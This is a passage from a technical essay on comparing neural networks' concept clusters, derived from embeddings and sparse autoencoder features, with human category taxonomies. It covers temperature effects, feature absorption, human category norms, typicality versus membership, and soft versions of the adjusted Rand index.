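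The clusters a concept belongs to depend on the cut-off. If tomato has activations of 6 for vegetable and 4 for fruit, a cut-off of 1 puts it in both clusters, a cut-off of 5 puts it in vegetable alone, and a cut-off of 7 puts it in neither. Very low cut-offs count incidental activations as membership. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds mainly to expressions of time such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A cut-off of zero, a common convention for SAEs, would put both of those political words in the time cluster.

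### The temperature effect

In a softmax, the temperature T determines how sharply memberships favour the nearest cluster. Take the six foods again, and suppose that a model's distances reproduce people's memberships exactly at T = 1. Apple and orange are 2.2 units closer to the fruit centre than to the vegetable centre, and tomato is 0.4 units closer. Carrot and cabbage are 2.2 units closer to the vegetable centre, and cucumber 0.4. With two clusters, the formula reduces to

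fruit membership = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_vegetable − d_fruit) / T))

The next table shows the effect of changing only T. The fifth column gives the average absolute difference between people's fruit memberships and the model's over the six foods.

| T | apple, orange | tomato | ARI after hardening | Average difference from people | sARI with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
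| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.22 |

ARI stays at 1 because the nearest centre has the highest membership at every temperature. The ratio of an item's membership in cluster k to its membership in cluster j is exp((d_ij − d_ik) / T), which is above 1 at any T if k is the nearer cluster. But as T rises, the memberships themselves go from nearly hard to nearly uniform. At T = 4, the average difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the analyst's choice of temperature, though it looks like real disagreement with people about what counts as a good fruit.

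The last column again shows sARI's lack of self-agreement. The score is lower at T = 1, where the memberships match people's exactly, than at T = 0.25. An analyst who tuned the temperature to maximise sARI would end up with hard labels.

Fuzzy c-means behaves the same way. If an item is at distance 1 from one centre and distance 2 from the other, its membership in the nearer cluster is 0.94 with exponent m = 1.5, 0.80 with the common choice m = 2, and 0.67 with m = 3. The item's label stays the same as long as the centres don't move. But the exponent also affects where the algorithm puts the centres, so rerunning the algorithm with a new m can move an item near the boundary into another cluster and change ARI.

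Comparing only the order of the items, such as whether apple is a more central fruit than coconut, avoids the dependence on T when there are two clusters, but changing T can change the order when there are three or more. Suppose apple is 1 unit closer to the fruit centre than to the vegetable centre and 10 units closer than to the nut centre, while coconut is 1.5 units closer to the fruit centre than to either of the others. At T = 1, apple has a fruit membership of 0.73 and coconut 0.69. At T = 0.5, apple has 0.88 and coconut 0.91. The comparison with human typicality would therefore give a different result even though the distances are the same.

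Distances between embeddings have no natural temperature, T. An image classifier's output probabilities have the temperature used in training, but they describe the network's predictions and not necessarily its categories. An analyst could choose the T that best fits people's memberships, as long as the score is then computed on items not used in the fitting. Otherwise, the score will understate the disagreement between the network and people. Reporting results for several temperatures is a simple further check.

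### Features that split and absorb each other

Memberships based on SAE features also depend on how many features the SAE has. In a larger SAE trained on the same network, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several narrower features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE, including separate features for letters and digits.

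Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only refine what smaller ones contain. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and compared their decoder directions. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the smallest. One of these unmatched features fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger one's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked.

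Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts that smaller ones keep apart. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might have six features and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE described each direction using about four of its 2,304 features. Those it used for the Albert Einstein direction included features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

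To check the meta-SAE's breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for many features. Still, the results make it hard to treat any one dictionary as the network's own list of concepts. They advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

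Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answers are known. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, and compared it with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the model. One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S" and identified such words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct and the share of cases detected). But it didn't fire on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead.

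That second feature contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from it, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model still encoded that "short" begins with S, but in a feature where an analyst wouldn't look for it.

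They also prove why this happens. Let f₁ be the direction for a general concept, say fruit, and f₂ the direction for a specific one, say apple, which never occurs without it. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The SAE's encoder and decoder directions for its two features are

- fruit feature: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁
- apple feature: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

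When the input is an apple, f₁ + f₂, the fruit feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the apple feature an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is perfect for every δ. The total activation, however, is 2 − δ, and training penalises total activation. If apples make up a share p of the inputs, absorption saves δp on average, so training favours full absorption, in which the fruit feature doesn't fire on apples at all.

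The saving grows with p, so it is larger for common examples than for rare ones. This can distort comparisons with human typicality. If a large dictionary has a feature for apple but none for quince, the fruit feature may fire fully on quince and hardly at all on apple. Memberships based on that feature would make apple a poor example of a fruit and quince an excellent one, the reverse of what most people would say, even if the network itself ranks them as people do.

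Absorption can be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the strength of the general concept varied between inputs. When both concepts were present at full strength, the general feature's activation was 0.22 instead of 1.00, and when the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the activation fell to zero. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the item in both cases.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one specific feature clearly activates in its place. Nearly all the evidence concerns spelling, so the rates may differ for categories such as fruit.

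Both effects can lower ARI. For example, we can cluster five fruits and five vegetables by each item's strongest SAE feature. If the SAE has one feature for fruit and one for vegetables, ARI against the human categories is 1. If apple gets its own feature and becomes a cluster of one, ARI falls to 0.82. If each of the five fruits gets its own feature, ARI falls to 0.53. These drops come only from changes in the SAE's dictionary, since the network is the same in all three cases.

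### Concepts spread over many features

A list of separate features is a poor fit for concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted different values into fixed sentences, such as 150 temperatures into "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations formed smooth shapes, which they call manifolds. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, and about 900 colours a bowl-like surface. Moving the activations along a shape changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

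An SAE can represent a circle in several ways. Two directions are enough to span the plane that contains the circle, so a small group of features could represent all of it, with every feature contributing to every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Each feature could also cover one stretch of the circle and be inactive elsewhere, which they call shattering. Dilution is between the two, where many partly redundant features overlap and no small group represents the whole circle.

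SAEs of five types, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, were trained and then tested on how much of each shape they could rebuild from a limited number of features. Accuracy kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is the pattern dilution produces. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit and others on years in the same decade, but no feature represented "year" as a whole.

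Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs with one another and found that their decoder directions matched only weakly, but their activations across a given shape were highly consistent. The SAEs therefore captured the same geometry with different features. Two SAEs could, for example, divide the colours between yellow and green at different points. An analyst who converted each set of activations into hard clusters could then get two different ARIs against English colour names from the same network.

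Grouping the features first may help, but shattered features are a difficulty for co-activation methods. Features for Monday and Thursday belong to one concept precisely because a given token rarely activates both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the on–off patterns. With s_i equal to +1 when feature i fires and −1 when it doesn't, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

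exp(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over features of h_i s_i)

The h terms account for how often each feature fires overall. Each J measures the direct link between two features, controlling for the others. J is positive for features that fire together and negative for features that exclude each other. A strong link of either sign is evidence that the two features belong to the same shape.

In a test on colours, days and temperatures, the Ising links and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity did not separate them. Li and colleagues did find a close relation between decoder directions and co-activation, but they looked at two or three very broad clusters and counted features as co-active if they fired anywhere within the same 256 tokens, which is long enough for a news article to mention both Monday and Thursday.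 The test on colours, days and temperatures compared narrower concepts but used only three features for each, so it is weak evidence for any one method. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features afterwards as a workaround, because features that respond to several shapes make the links less clear.

### Matryoshka and hierarchical autoencoders

Other researchers have changed the SAE so that general features survive. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the features and train several dictionaries at once, each containing the previous one, like Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and training minimises the sum of the errors.

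This removes much of the gain from absorption. If "fruit" is among the first 2,048 features and "apple" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to represent apples without the apple feature. Its error would increase if the fruit feature did not activate on apples. With an average of 40 active features per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. Their SAE needed an average of one feature per letter instead of three. However, it explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 and took about 50 percent longer to train.

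That is a large improvement with a small drawback, but the design protects a general feature only from features in later blocks, so two features in the same block can still absorb one another. *SAE++* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an error in an early feature also carries over into every larger dictionary, since each one reuses the features before it. Nesting does not make features reproducible either, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different training runs may still produce different ones. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that current designs for images still suffer from absorption, including a soft form in which the general feature weakens as the specific one strengthens. Matryoshka SAEs were also one of the five types that Bhalla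 and colleagues trained, so nesting has not been shown to fix dilution. A newer proposal, *C²R* (2026), leaves the dictionary flat and penalises redundant activations directly.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 subfeatures, which runs only when the top-level feature is active, so a "corgi" subfeature under "dog" can't fire unless "dog" does. At most one subfeature per parent can fire at a time. One learned top-level feature responded to marriage and had subfeatures for divorce and engagement.

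On Gemma-2-2B, this design had less absorption and better reconstructions than a standard SAE. It also duplicated fewer features across languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation, and counted the features that appeared in only one list. For English and French, the average was 8.4 out of a possible 16, against 9.8 for the standard SAE. This gain is modest, and they report that some features remain hard to interpret.

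The fixed structure causes two problems for comparisons with a taxonomy. Each subfeature has a single parent, so if tomato is both a fruit and a vegetable, the SAE needs a tomato subfeature under each. The architecture also guarantees that a subfeature fires only with its parent, so that pattern isn't evidence that the network organises its concepts hierarchically.

Parent-child pairs identified after training can be spurious, because a feature that fires very often will accompany almost any other. The usual rule requires only that the parent fire nearly whenever the child does. Cao and colleagues describe a feature that was active on 20 percent of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet counted under this rule as the parent of many specific features. They therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the direction that best detects the child's concept,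 which they find with a probe. This condition rejected the link between the time feature and the feature for political parties, but kept the time feature's links to two other children that fired on expressions of time.

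## Preparing a human taxonomy as the reference

Preparing a human taxonomy as the reference requires as many decisions as extracting cluster memberships from a network. Researchers usually take the taxonomy from a dictionary, an image collection or a psychological experiment. These sources differ in which items they cover, how finely they divide them, and whether an item can belong partly to a category or to several categories at once.

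### Sources of human categories

WordNet is a dictionary of English arranged by meaning. Its basic unit, the synset, is a set of words with the same meaning, such as "couch" and "sofa". Each synset links to more general ones, called its parents. The 2025 edition contains 161,705 words in 120,630 synsets. A synset can have more than one parent, so a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. Membership is all-or-nothing, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is.

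ImageNet sorts photographs by WordNet synset. Most researchers use a subset of 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, and every image in it has one label. That makes it a hard partition, though a very uneven one, since about 120 of the classes are dog breeds. An analyst who wants broader groups has to follow WordNet's links upward, where some concepts again have several parents.

Psychologists' category norms are lists of items with average judgements from a group of people. Rosch's typicality ratings covered eight categories of six items each in 1973 and ten categories in 1975. McCloskey and Glucksberg used 18 categories. They had 30 Princeton students decide whether each item belonged to its category, and 24 others rate its typicality from 1 to 10. The share of students who said yes can serve as an item's graded membership, and the majority answer as its hard label. Shani and colleagues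 used the norms from all three studies to test language models.

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, chose their items more systematically, starting from a list of about 40,000 English words and keeping concrete nouns that a photograph can show. This left 1,854 object concepts. Online workers then proposed categories for each object, and other workers picked the best proposal. Only 926 concepts fell into the 27 categories with at least 15 members. Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023), in *THINGSplus*, expanded the 27 categories to 53, themselves assigned the members, and collected typicality scores for every member.

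The THINGS project had also collected 4.70 million similarity judgements by 2023. For each one, a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The judgements show how alike two objects seem to people. To get categories from them, an analyst has to cluster the objects, with the same choices of method and settings as for a network's embeddings.

| Reference | Hard labels | Graded membership | Overlap |
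|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | after choosing a level and one parent per item | no | yes |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | yes | no | no |
| Rosch's ratings | only by treating each list as a category | no, typicality instead | possible, if an item is on two lists |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg | majority answer | share of people who said yes | possible, since each pair is a separate question |
| THINGSplus | for the 784 concepts in exactly one category | no, typicality instead | yes, for 664 concepts |
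| THINGS similarity judgements | only after clustering | only after soft clustering | only after overlapping clustering |

References can differ on the same items. Hebart and colleagues compared the workers' categories with WordNet's. The two bird categories have 27 members each and share 26, but the workers' container category has 28 members and WordNet's has 139. The container categories differ partly because WordNet makes "wheeled vehicle" a child of both "vehicle" and "container", so a car counts as a container, which few people would say. Scoring against WordNet would therefore penalize a network for separating cars from boxes, as ordinary speakers do.

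Stoinski and colleagues checked their categories against Rosch's 1975 lists, using only items in both collections. On average, 68 percent of Rosch's category members were also members in THINGSplus. The figure was 28 out of 34 for fruit but only 6 out of 30 for toys, because Rosch's toys include the football, the drum and the swing. Her vegetables include the mushroom, which THINGSplus leaves out. Part of the difference may come from the task. Hampton (1998) points out in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* that asking how good an example something is presupposes that it is a member. An item's place on a typicality list is therefore weak evidence that people accept it as a member.

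The choice of items also limits what the reference can test. Hebart and colleagues showed people a photograph of each of 3,228 candidate concepts and dropped 706 because people gave them a more general name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. The robin was one of those dropped, so researchers cannot use these items to test whether a network treats it as a central bird. The most typical bird in THINGSplus is the eagle.

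### How far people agree

The students in the 1978 experiment agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. When they repeated the task a month later, they gave the same answer 88 percent of the time on average. They were less consistent on borderline items, reversing up to 22 percent of their answers.

Even 88 percent consistency corresponds to a modest ARI. If half the items on a long list are members, and a person changes 12 percent of their answers in each half, the ARI between the two sessions is about (1 − 2 × 0.12)² = 0.58. A network that scored 0.58 against the person's first answers would match them as well as the person does a month later. If the person changed 22 percent of their answers in each half, the ARI would be 0.31.

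A reference based on majority answers is more stable than one based on a single person's answers, because individual changes of mind partly cancel out, so a network can score higher against it. To estimate the highest achievable score for a particular data set, an analyst can randomly split the participants into two halves, build a reference from each and score one against the other.

People still disagree about how to classify things when they know what the classification is for. When students at the University of Chicago imagined classifying fish for an environmental agency, or fruit for a mail-order catalogue, 17 to 18 percent of their answers differed from the majority, compared with just under 19 percent for students who got no such story.

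Typicality ratings show a similar spread. Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, cite findings by Lawrence Barsalou that two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3 to 0.6 on average, and one person's ratings on two occasions at about 0.8. Yet the reliability of group averages can exceed 0.9. These figures are compatible. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared part with a personal part, and call the correlation between two people r. The correlation with the shared part is then

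- for one person, √r
- for the average of k people, √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.3, this gives 0.55 for one person and 0.96 for the average of thirty. A network that correlates at 0.6 with average ratings is therefore well below the ceiling, but it may still match the average about as well as an ordinary person does.

Averages can also hide differences between people's concepts. Hampton and Passanisi describe an analysis by Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms in which people fell into two or more groups for five of eight categories. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80 percent of the time but hiking only 40 percent of the time, and another group did the reverse. If the groups were the same size and their rates were exactly reversed, billiards and hiking would both average 0.6, which matches neither group. A network that matched one group perfectly would look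 wrong on both items.

They also mention that people tend to count both roller skates and skateboards as vehicles, or neither, which bears on the independence problem in sARI. If half of them count both and half count neither, each item has a membership of 0.5. Multiplying the memberships gives a probability of only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 that the two are on the same side of the boundary, although everyone puts them on the same side. The item averages don't show that the answers were linked, so it is worth keeping each person's answers.

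### Typicality is not membership

Many data sets include typicality ratings but no membership judgements. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 does not make them valid memberships. A penguin is a far less typical bird than a robin but just as fully a bird, so its rescaled rating would understate its membership.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this example to argue that typicality and membership reflect different psychological processes. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) replies that both could depend on similarity to the category's prototype, an idealised average member. Typicality keeps rising as similarity increases, while membership stays near 0 for dissimilar items, climbs around a threshold and then levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both past the threshold, so they differ only in typicality.

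Hampton had already tested this threshold model in 1998 on 482 items from the McCloskey and Glucksberg data. After adjusting the ratings for differences between the category lists, he predicted the share of people who would accept an item as

share = Φ(−2.91 + 0.57T)

where T is the item's typicality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The table compares this with simply stretching the ten-point scale to run from 0 to 1.

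| Typicality T | Simple rescaling, (T − 1)/9 | Share predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

An item rated 7 has a rescaled value of 0.67, which suggests a borderline case, but the model predicts that 86 percent of people would accept it. The correlation between the predicted and actual percentages of people accepting each item was 0.93, or 0.85 for the 324 items with actual acceptance between 5 and 95 percent.

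The model's predictions were far off for 36 items. People accepted the tomato and the olive as fruits more often than their typicality predicted, and the whale, the porpoise and the seal as fish less often. Hampton suggests that typicality ratings depend more on appearance, and membership decisions more on an item's underlying nature. Unfamiliarity also lowers typicality ratings. People gave the euglena, a single-celled organism, a lower rating than its acceptance as an animal would suggest. So even a well-fitted curve can't replace membership judgements for the items where a disagreement with a network would be most interesting.

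The typicality scores in THINGSplus are even less suitable as memberships. Participants sorted up to eight members of a category from most to least typical, and the score is an average of the resulting ranks. Apple scores 0.84 as a fruit and mulberry 0.07, although both are fruits. Stoinski and colleagues advise interpreting the scores only as a ranking.

Dividing an item's category scores so that they sum to 1 can make one of the best examples of two categories look much like one of the worst. The lamp scores 0.81 for lighting and 0.80 for home decor, the highest in both categories. The slicer scores 0.10 for electronic device and 0.14 for kitchen appliance, the lowest in both. After division, the lamp has about 0.50 and 0.50, and the slicer 0.42 and 0.58.

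### When membership is all-or-none

Rosch and Mervis wrote in 1975 that most traditions of thought had treated category membership as all-or-none. On this classical view, a category is defined by a set of features, and something belongs to the category if and only if it has all of them. This is clearly right for some concepts, such as grandmother, which means the mother of a parent. In Hampton's example, white hair and a habit of baking cookies make someone a more typical grandmother but don't affect her membership in the category.

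For everyday categories, definitions are much harder to find, and people don't always apply the ones that exist. Hampton describes an experiment in which people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants called it a zebra, although it is one by descent.

Graded averages alone don't refute the classical view. If each person drew a sharp line around "vegetable" but in a different place, the share of people who include an item would still vary smoothly from 0 to 1. The same would happen if vegetables had a true definition that some people didn't know. It is harder to explain this way why people change their minds, though a defender of the classical view could say they were unsure of the facts or had different purposes in mind on the two occasions.

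In a soft comparison, a reference value of 0.6 can mean that 60 percent of people accept the item, that one person accepts it to a degree of 0.6, or that its true status is uncertain. The network's membership values should represent the same quantity as the reference values they are subtracted from. For categories with an agreed definition, the reference values should be 0 and 1. A network that gives the penguin a membership of 0.6 in the bird category is then wrong, even if that value matches people's typicality ratings. The analyst can test for that match separately by correlating the network's values with typicality ratings among the birds. A single study may need hard values for birds and graded values for furniture.

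### Choosing the level

A taxonomy with several levels offers several possible references, and ARI can be lower simply because the network's clusters and the chosen reference are at different levels, even if they don't conflict. Suppose a network groups eight foods into four pairs: apple with pear, orange with lemon, carrot with parsnip, and cabbage with lettuce. The taxonomy has two groups of four, fruit and vegetables. Each pair lies inside one of these groups, so the network's clusters differ from the taxonomy only in being finer.

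The eight foods form 28 pairs. The network puts 4 of them together, the taxonomy puts 12 together, and all 4 of the network's pairs are among the 12. Shuffling would give 4 × 12/28 = 1.71 on average, so

ARI = (4 − 1.71) / (½(4 + 12) − 1.71) = 0.36

Another network has two groups that match the taxonomy, except that the carrot is among the fruits. Its ARI is 0.49, which is higher than that of the network with no mistakes.

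The two cases differ in their pair counts. In the network with four groups, b is 0, because no two foods are together in the network and apart in the taxonomy. In the other network, b is 4, one pair for each fruit that shares a group with the carrot. The effect of level persists in larger data sets. With ten large categories of equal size, a network that splits each one into two equal parts gets an ARI of 0.64, and one that splits each into five equal parts gets 0.31.

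A common choice is what psychologists call the basic level, which is the level of "chair" rather than "furniture" or "desk chair". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that categories at this level carry the most information and are the most distinct from one another. When they asked people to name pictures, they got 1,595 basic-level names, 14 more specific names and one more general name, according to *Nature of Categories*.

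The basic level varies between people. According to the chapter, people in less industrialised societies tend to use words equivalent to "trout" and "finch" where North Americans would say "fish" and "bird", and experts also prefer more specific names. ImageNet's classes are often more specific than everyday names too. Hebart and colleagues found that 334 of the 1,000 classes match a concept in THINGS and another 212 are narrower versions of one. An analyst can report the network's score at each of several levels, or use a score that covers a whole hierarchy.

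### Several parents and missing items

Some items have several parents only because one category contains another. A dog is both a mammal and an animal, so choosing a level of the taxonomy determines its label. But choosing a level won't give a single label to every object like the chainsaw, which belongs to six categories in THINGSplus.

Keeping only the concepts that belong to exactly one category would leave 784 of the original 1,854 and remove the overlap that a soft comparison is supposed to examine. Assigning each concept to its most typical category keeps more of them, but it forces each concept into one group, just as taking the strongest cluster does on the network side. Dividing membership equally gives the chainsaw, which belongs to six categories, a membership of 1/6 in each, as though it were a poor example of all of them. The only option that preserves the original judgements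 is to record each concept as a full member of every category it belongs to and use a score for overlapping groups.

Items without any category need a different treatment. THINGSplus has 406 of them, including altar, backdrop and fire. Putting them all in one "other" cluster would count 82,215 pairs as belonging together, more than the 58,941 pairs within food and animals combined, although nobody judged an altar to be like a fire. Giving each item its own cluster would penalise the network for grouping any two of them, even if the grouping made sense. It is usually better to leave them out of the score, as long as the analyst reports how many there were. Here, the score would then cover 78 percent of the concepts.

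## Scores for memberships that sum to one

A researcher who has memberships for the same items from both a network and people can compare them without labels. As DeWolfe and Andrews point out, many soft versions of the Rand index work in two steps. The first step gives each pair of items, separately in each partition, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they belong together. We can call this number the pair's bond. The second step compares the pair's bond in one partition, u, with its bond in the other, v. The score is the average result over all pairs.

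In a hard partition, the bond is 1 for two items in the same cluster and 0 for two items in different clusters. The second step can then use either of two formulas:

- product form: uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)
- difference form: 1 − |u − v|

With hard memberships, the difference form and the product form both equal 1 when the partitions agree about a pair and 0 when they disagree, so both give the ordinary Rand index. With soft memberships, the results differ. If two foods have a bond of 0.5 in both partitions, the partitions agree exactly about that pair, and the difference form gives 1, but the product form gives 0.5.

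### Scores that fail the self-comparison

Like sARI, several well-known indices lack self-agreement, often because of the product form.

The 2007 index by Frigui and colleagues defines the bond between two items as the probability that they share a cluster if each item's cluster is drawn independently, then applies the product form. For the six foods introduced earlier, people's memberships score 0.59 against themselves but 0.67 against the hard taxonomy. This happens because matching a bond of 0.8 with another 0.8 gives 0.68, while matching it with 1 gives 0.8. A partition can therefore score higher by being harder than the one it should reproduce.

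Brouwer's 2009 index improves the first step by defining the bond between two items as the cosine similarity of their membership lists. Two foods with identical memberships therefore always have a bond of 1, even if both are borderline. But the index keeps the product form, and comparing people's memberships with themselves gives a score of 0.72.

Campello's 2007 index uses fuzzy logic. Two foods are together if both are fruits or both are vegetables. To calculate the degree to which this holds, "and" is commonly replaced with the smaller of two memberships and "or" with the larger. In the human taxonomy, apple has a fruit membership of 0.9 and tomato 0.6, so the pair is together to degree 0.6 and apart to degree 0.4. Comparing this taxonomy with itself adds 0.6 to the count of pairs together in both partitions and 0.4 to the count of pairs apart in both. It also adds 0.4 to each of the two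 disagreement counts, even though the partitions are identical.

The 2010 index by Anderson and colleagues uses the same table as sARI and has the same faults, including negative pair counts. But it is fast, because it doesn't go through the pairs one by one.

These faults matter little when clusters are clear. Amodio and colleagues generated 100 points from two well-separated clouds, computed soft memberships with fuzzy c-means and scored them against the true groups. Campello's index and the score by Hüllermeier and colleagues both gave 0.978, Brouwer's index gave 0.985 and Anderson's gave 0.971. With tighter clouds, all four were above 0.998. But the true groups were hard, so this comparison couldn't show whether an index fails to give a soft partition a perfect score against itself.

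Horta and Campello tested for that by running 25 scores that accept soft partitions, including their own, on data with nine overlapping clusters. Only five gave the reference solution the maximum of 1 for both fuzzy c-means and Gaussian mixtures. When they then scored randomly generated soft partitions with different numbers of clusters, only one of those five, their adjusted frand index, kept a roughly constant average near zero. A 2011 version of Anderson's index, which divides by the self-comparison score, passed the first test but gave some random pairs scores above its supposed maximum.

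### The normalised degree of concordance

Hüllermeier and colleagues measure the bond by the distance between two items' memberships. If P_k(x) is the membership of item x in cluster k, the bond between x and y is

u = 1 − ½ × sum over all clusters k of |P_k(x) − P_k(y)|

The factor of ½ makes the distance 1 for items that have no cluster in common. With two clusters, the bond is simply 1 minus the difference in fruit membership. The score, called the normalised degree of concordance, applies the difference form:

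concordance = 1 − average over all pairs of |u − v|

Any partition scores 1 against itself, because u and v are then equal for every pair. For hard partitions, the score equals the Rand index. One minus the score behaves like an ordinary distance, so if a model scores 0.9 against people and 0.9 against a second model, the second model scores at least 0.8 against people.

Three pairs are enough to show how the foods behave.

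| Pair | Bond, people | Bond, model | Difference | Pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple and tomato | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 5 |
| apple and orange | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 |
| apple and carrot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |

The differences over all 15 pairs add up to 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6, an average of 0.24 per pair. The concordance between people and the model is therefore 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so the score reflects the reversal of typicality that ARI misses.

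### An exact chance level

A concordance of 0.76 is hard to interpret without a baseline, just like a raw Rand index. Amodio and colleagues therefore proposed the Adjusted Concordance Index (ACI), which applies the usual correction:

ACI = (concordance − expected concordance) / (1 − expected concordance)

They illustrate it with two random soft partitions of four items into two clusters. The memberships in the first cluster are 0.29, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.88 in one partition, and 0.94, 0.05, 0.53 and 0.89 in the other.

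| Pair | Bond, first partition | Bond, second partition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1–3 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 1–4 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 2–3 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2–4 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 3–4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The average difference is 0.3633, so the concordance is 0.6367. To find the chance level, Amodio and colleagues put the six bonds of each partition into every possible order, 720 in all, and averaged the concordance. The result is 0.6972, which gives

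ACI = (0.6367 − 0.6972) / (1 − 0.6972) = −0.20

Hardening the two partitions first gives an ARI of exactly 0.

Longer lists have far too many orders to try, so Amodio and colleagues suggest averaging over a random selection. That isn't necessary. When we shuffle the items, a pair from one partition is equally likely to meet any of the M pairs from the other. The expected difference is therefore the plain average over all pairs of pairs:

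expected concordance = 1 − (1/M²) × sum of |u − v| over every u in one partition and every v in the other

In the four-item example, the 36 differences add up to 10.90. Their average is 0.3028, and 1 − 0.3028 is again 0.6972. Shuffling the four items themselves, which allows only 24 orders, gives the same expected value because each pair is still matched with every pair equally often.

For the foods, the 225 differences average 0.295, so the chance level is 0.705 and

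ACI = (0.76 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.19

Going through every pair of pairs would be slow for a large taxonomy. The 1,854 concepts in THINGS form about 1.7 million pairs, and so about 3 trillion pairs of pairs. Horta and Campello avoid this by sorting the two lists of bonds. For each bond in one list, running totals then give the number and sum of the smaller bonds in the other, so one pass through each list is enough. They designed the method for their own index, but it works equally well for ACI.

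Amodio and colleagues regard negative values as uninteresting and suggest that one can set them to zero. A researcher who averages many comparisons should keep them, because the scores for random partitions average zero only if the negative values are included.

### The frand index

Horta and Campello keep the difference form but use the same bond as Frigui and colleagues, the probability that two items share a cluster if each is assigned independently:

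u = sum over all clusters k of P_k(x) × P_k(y)

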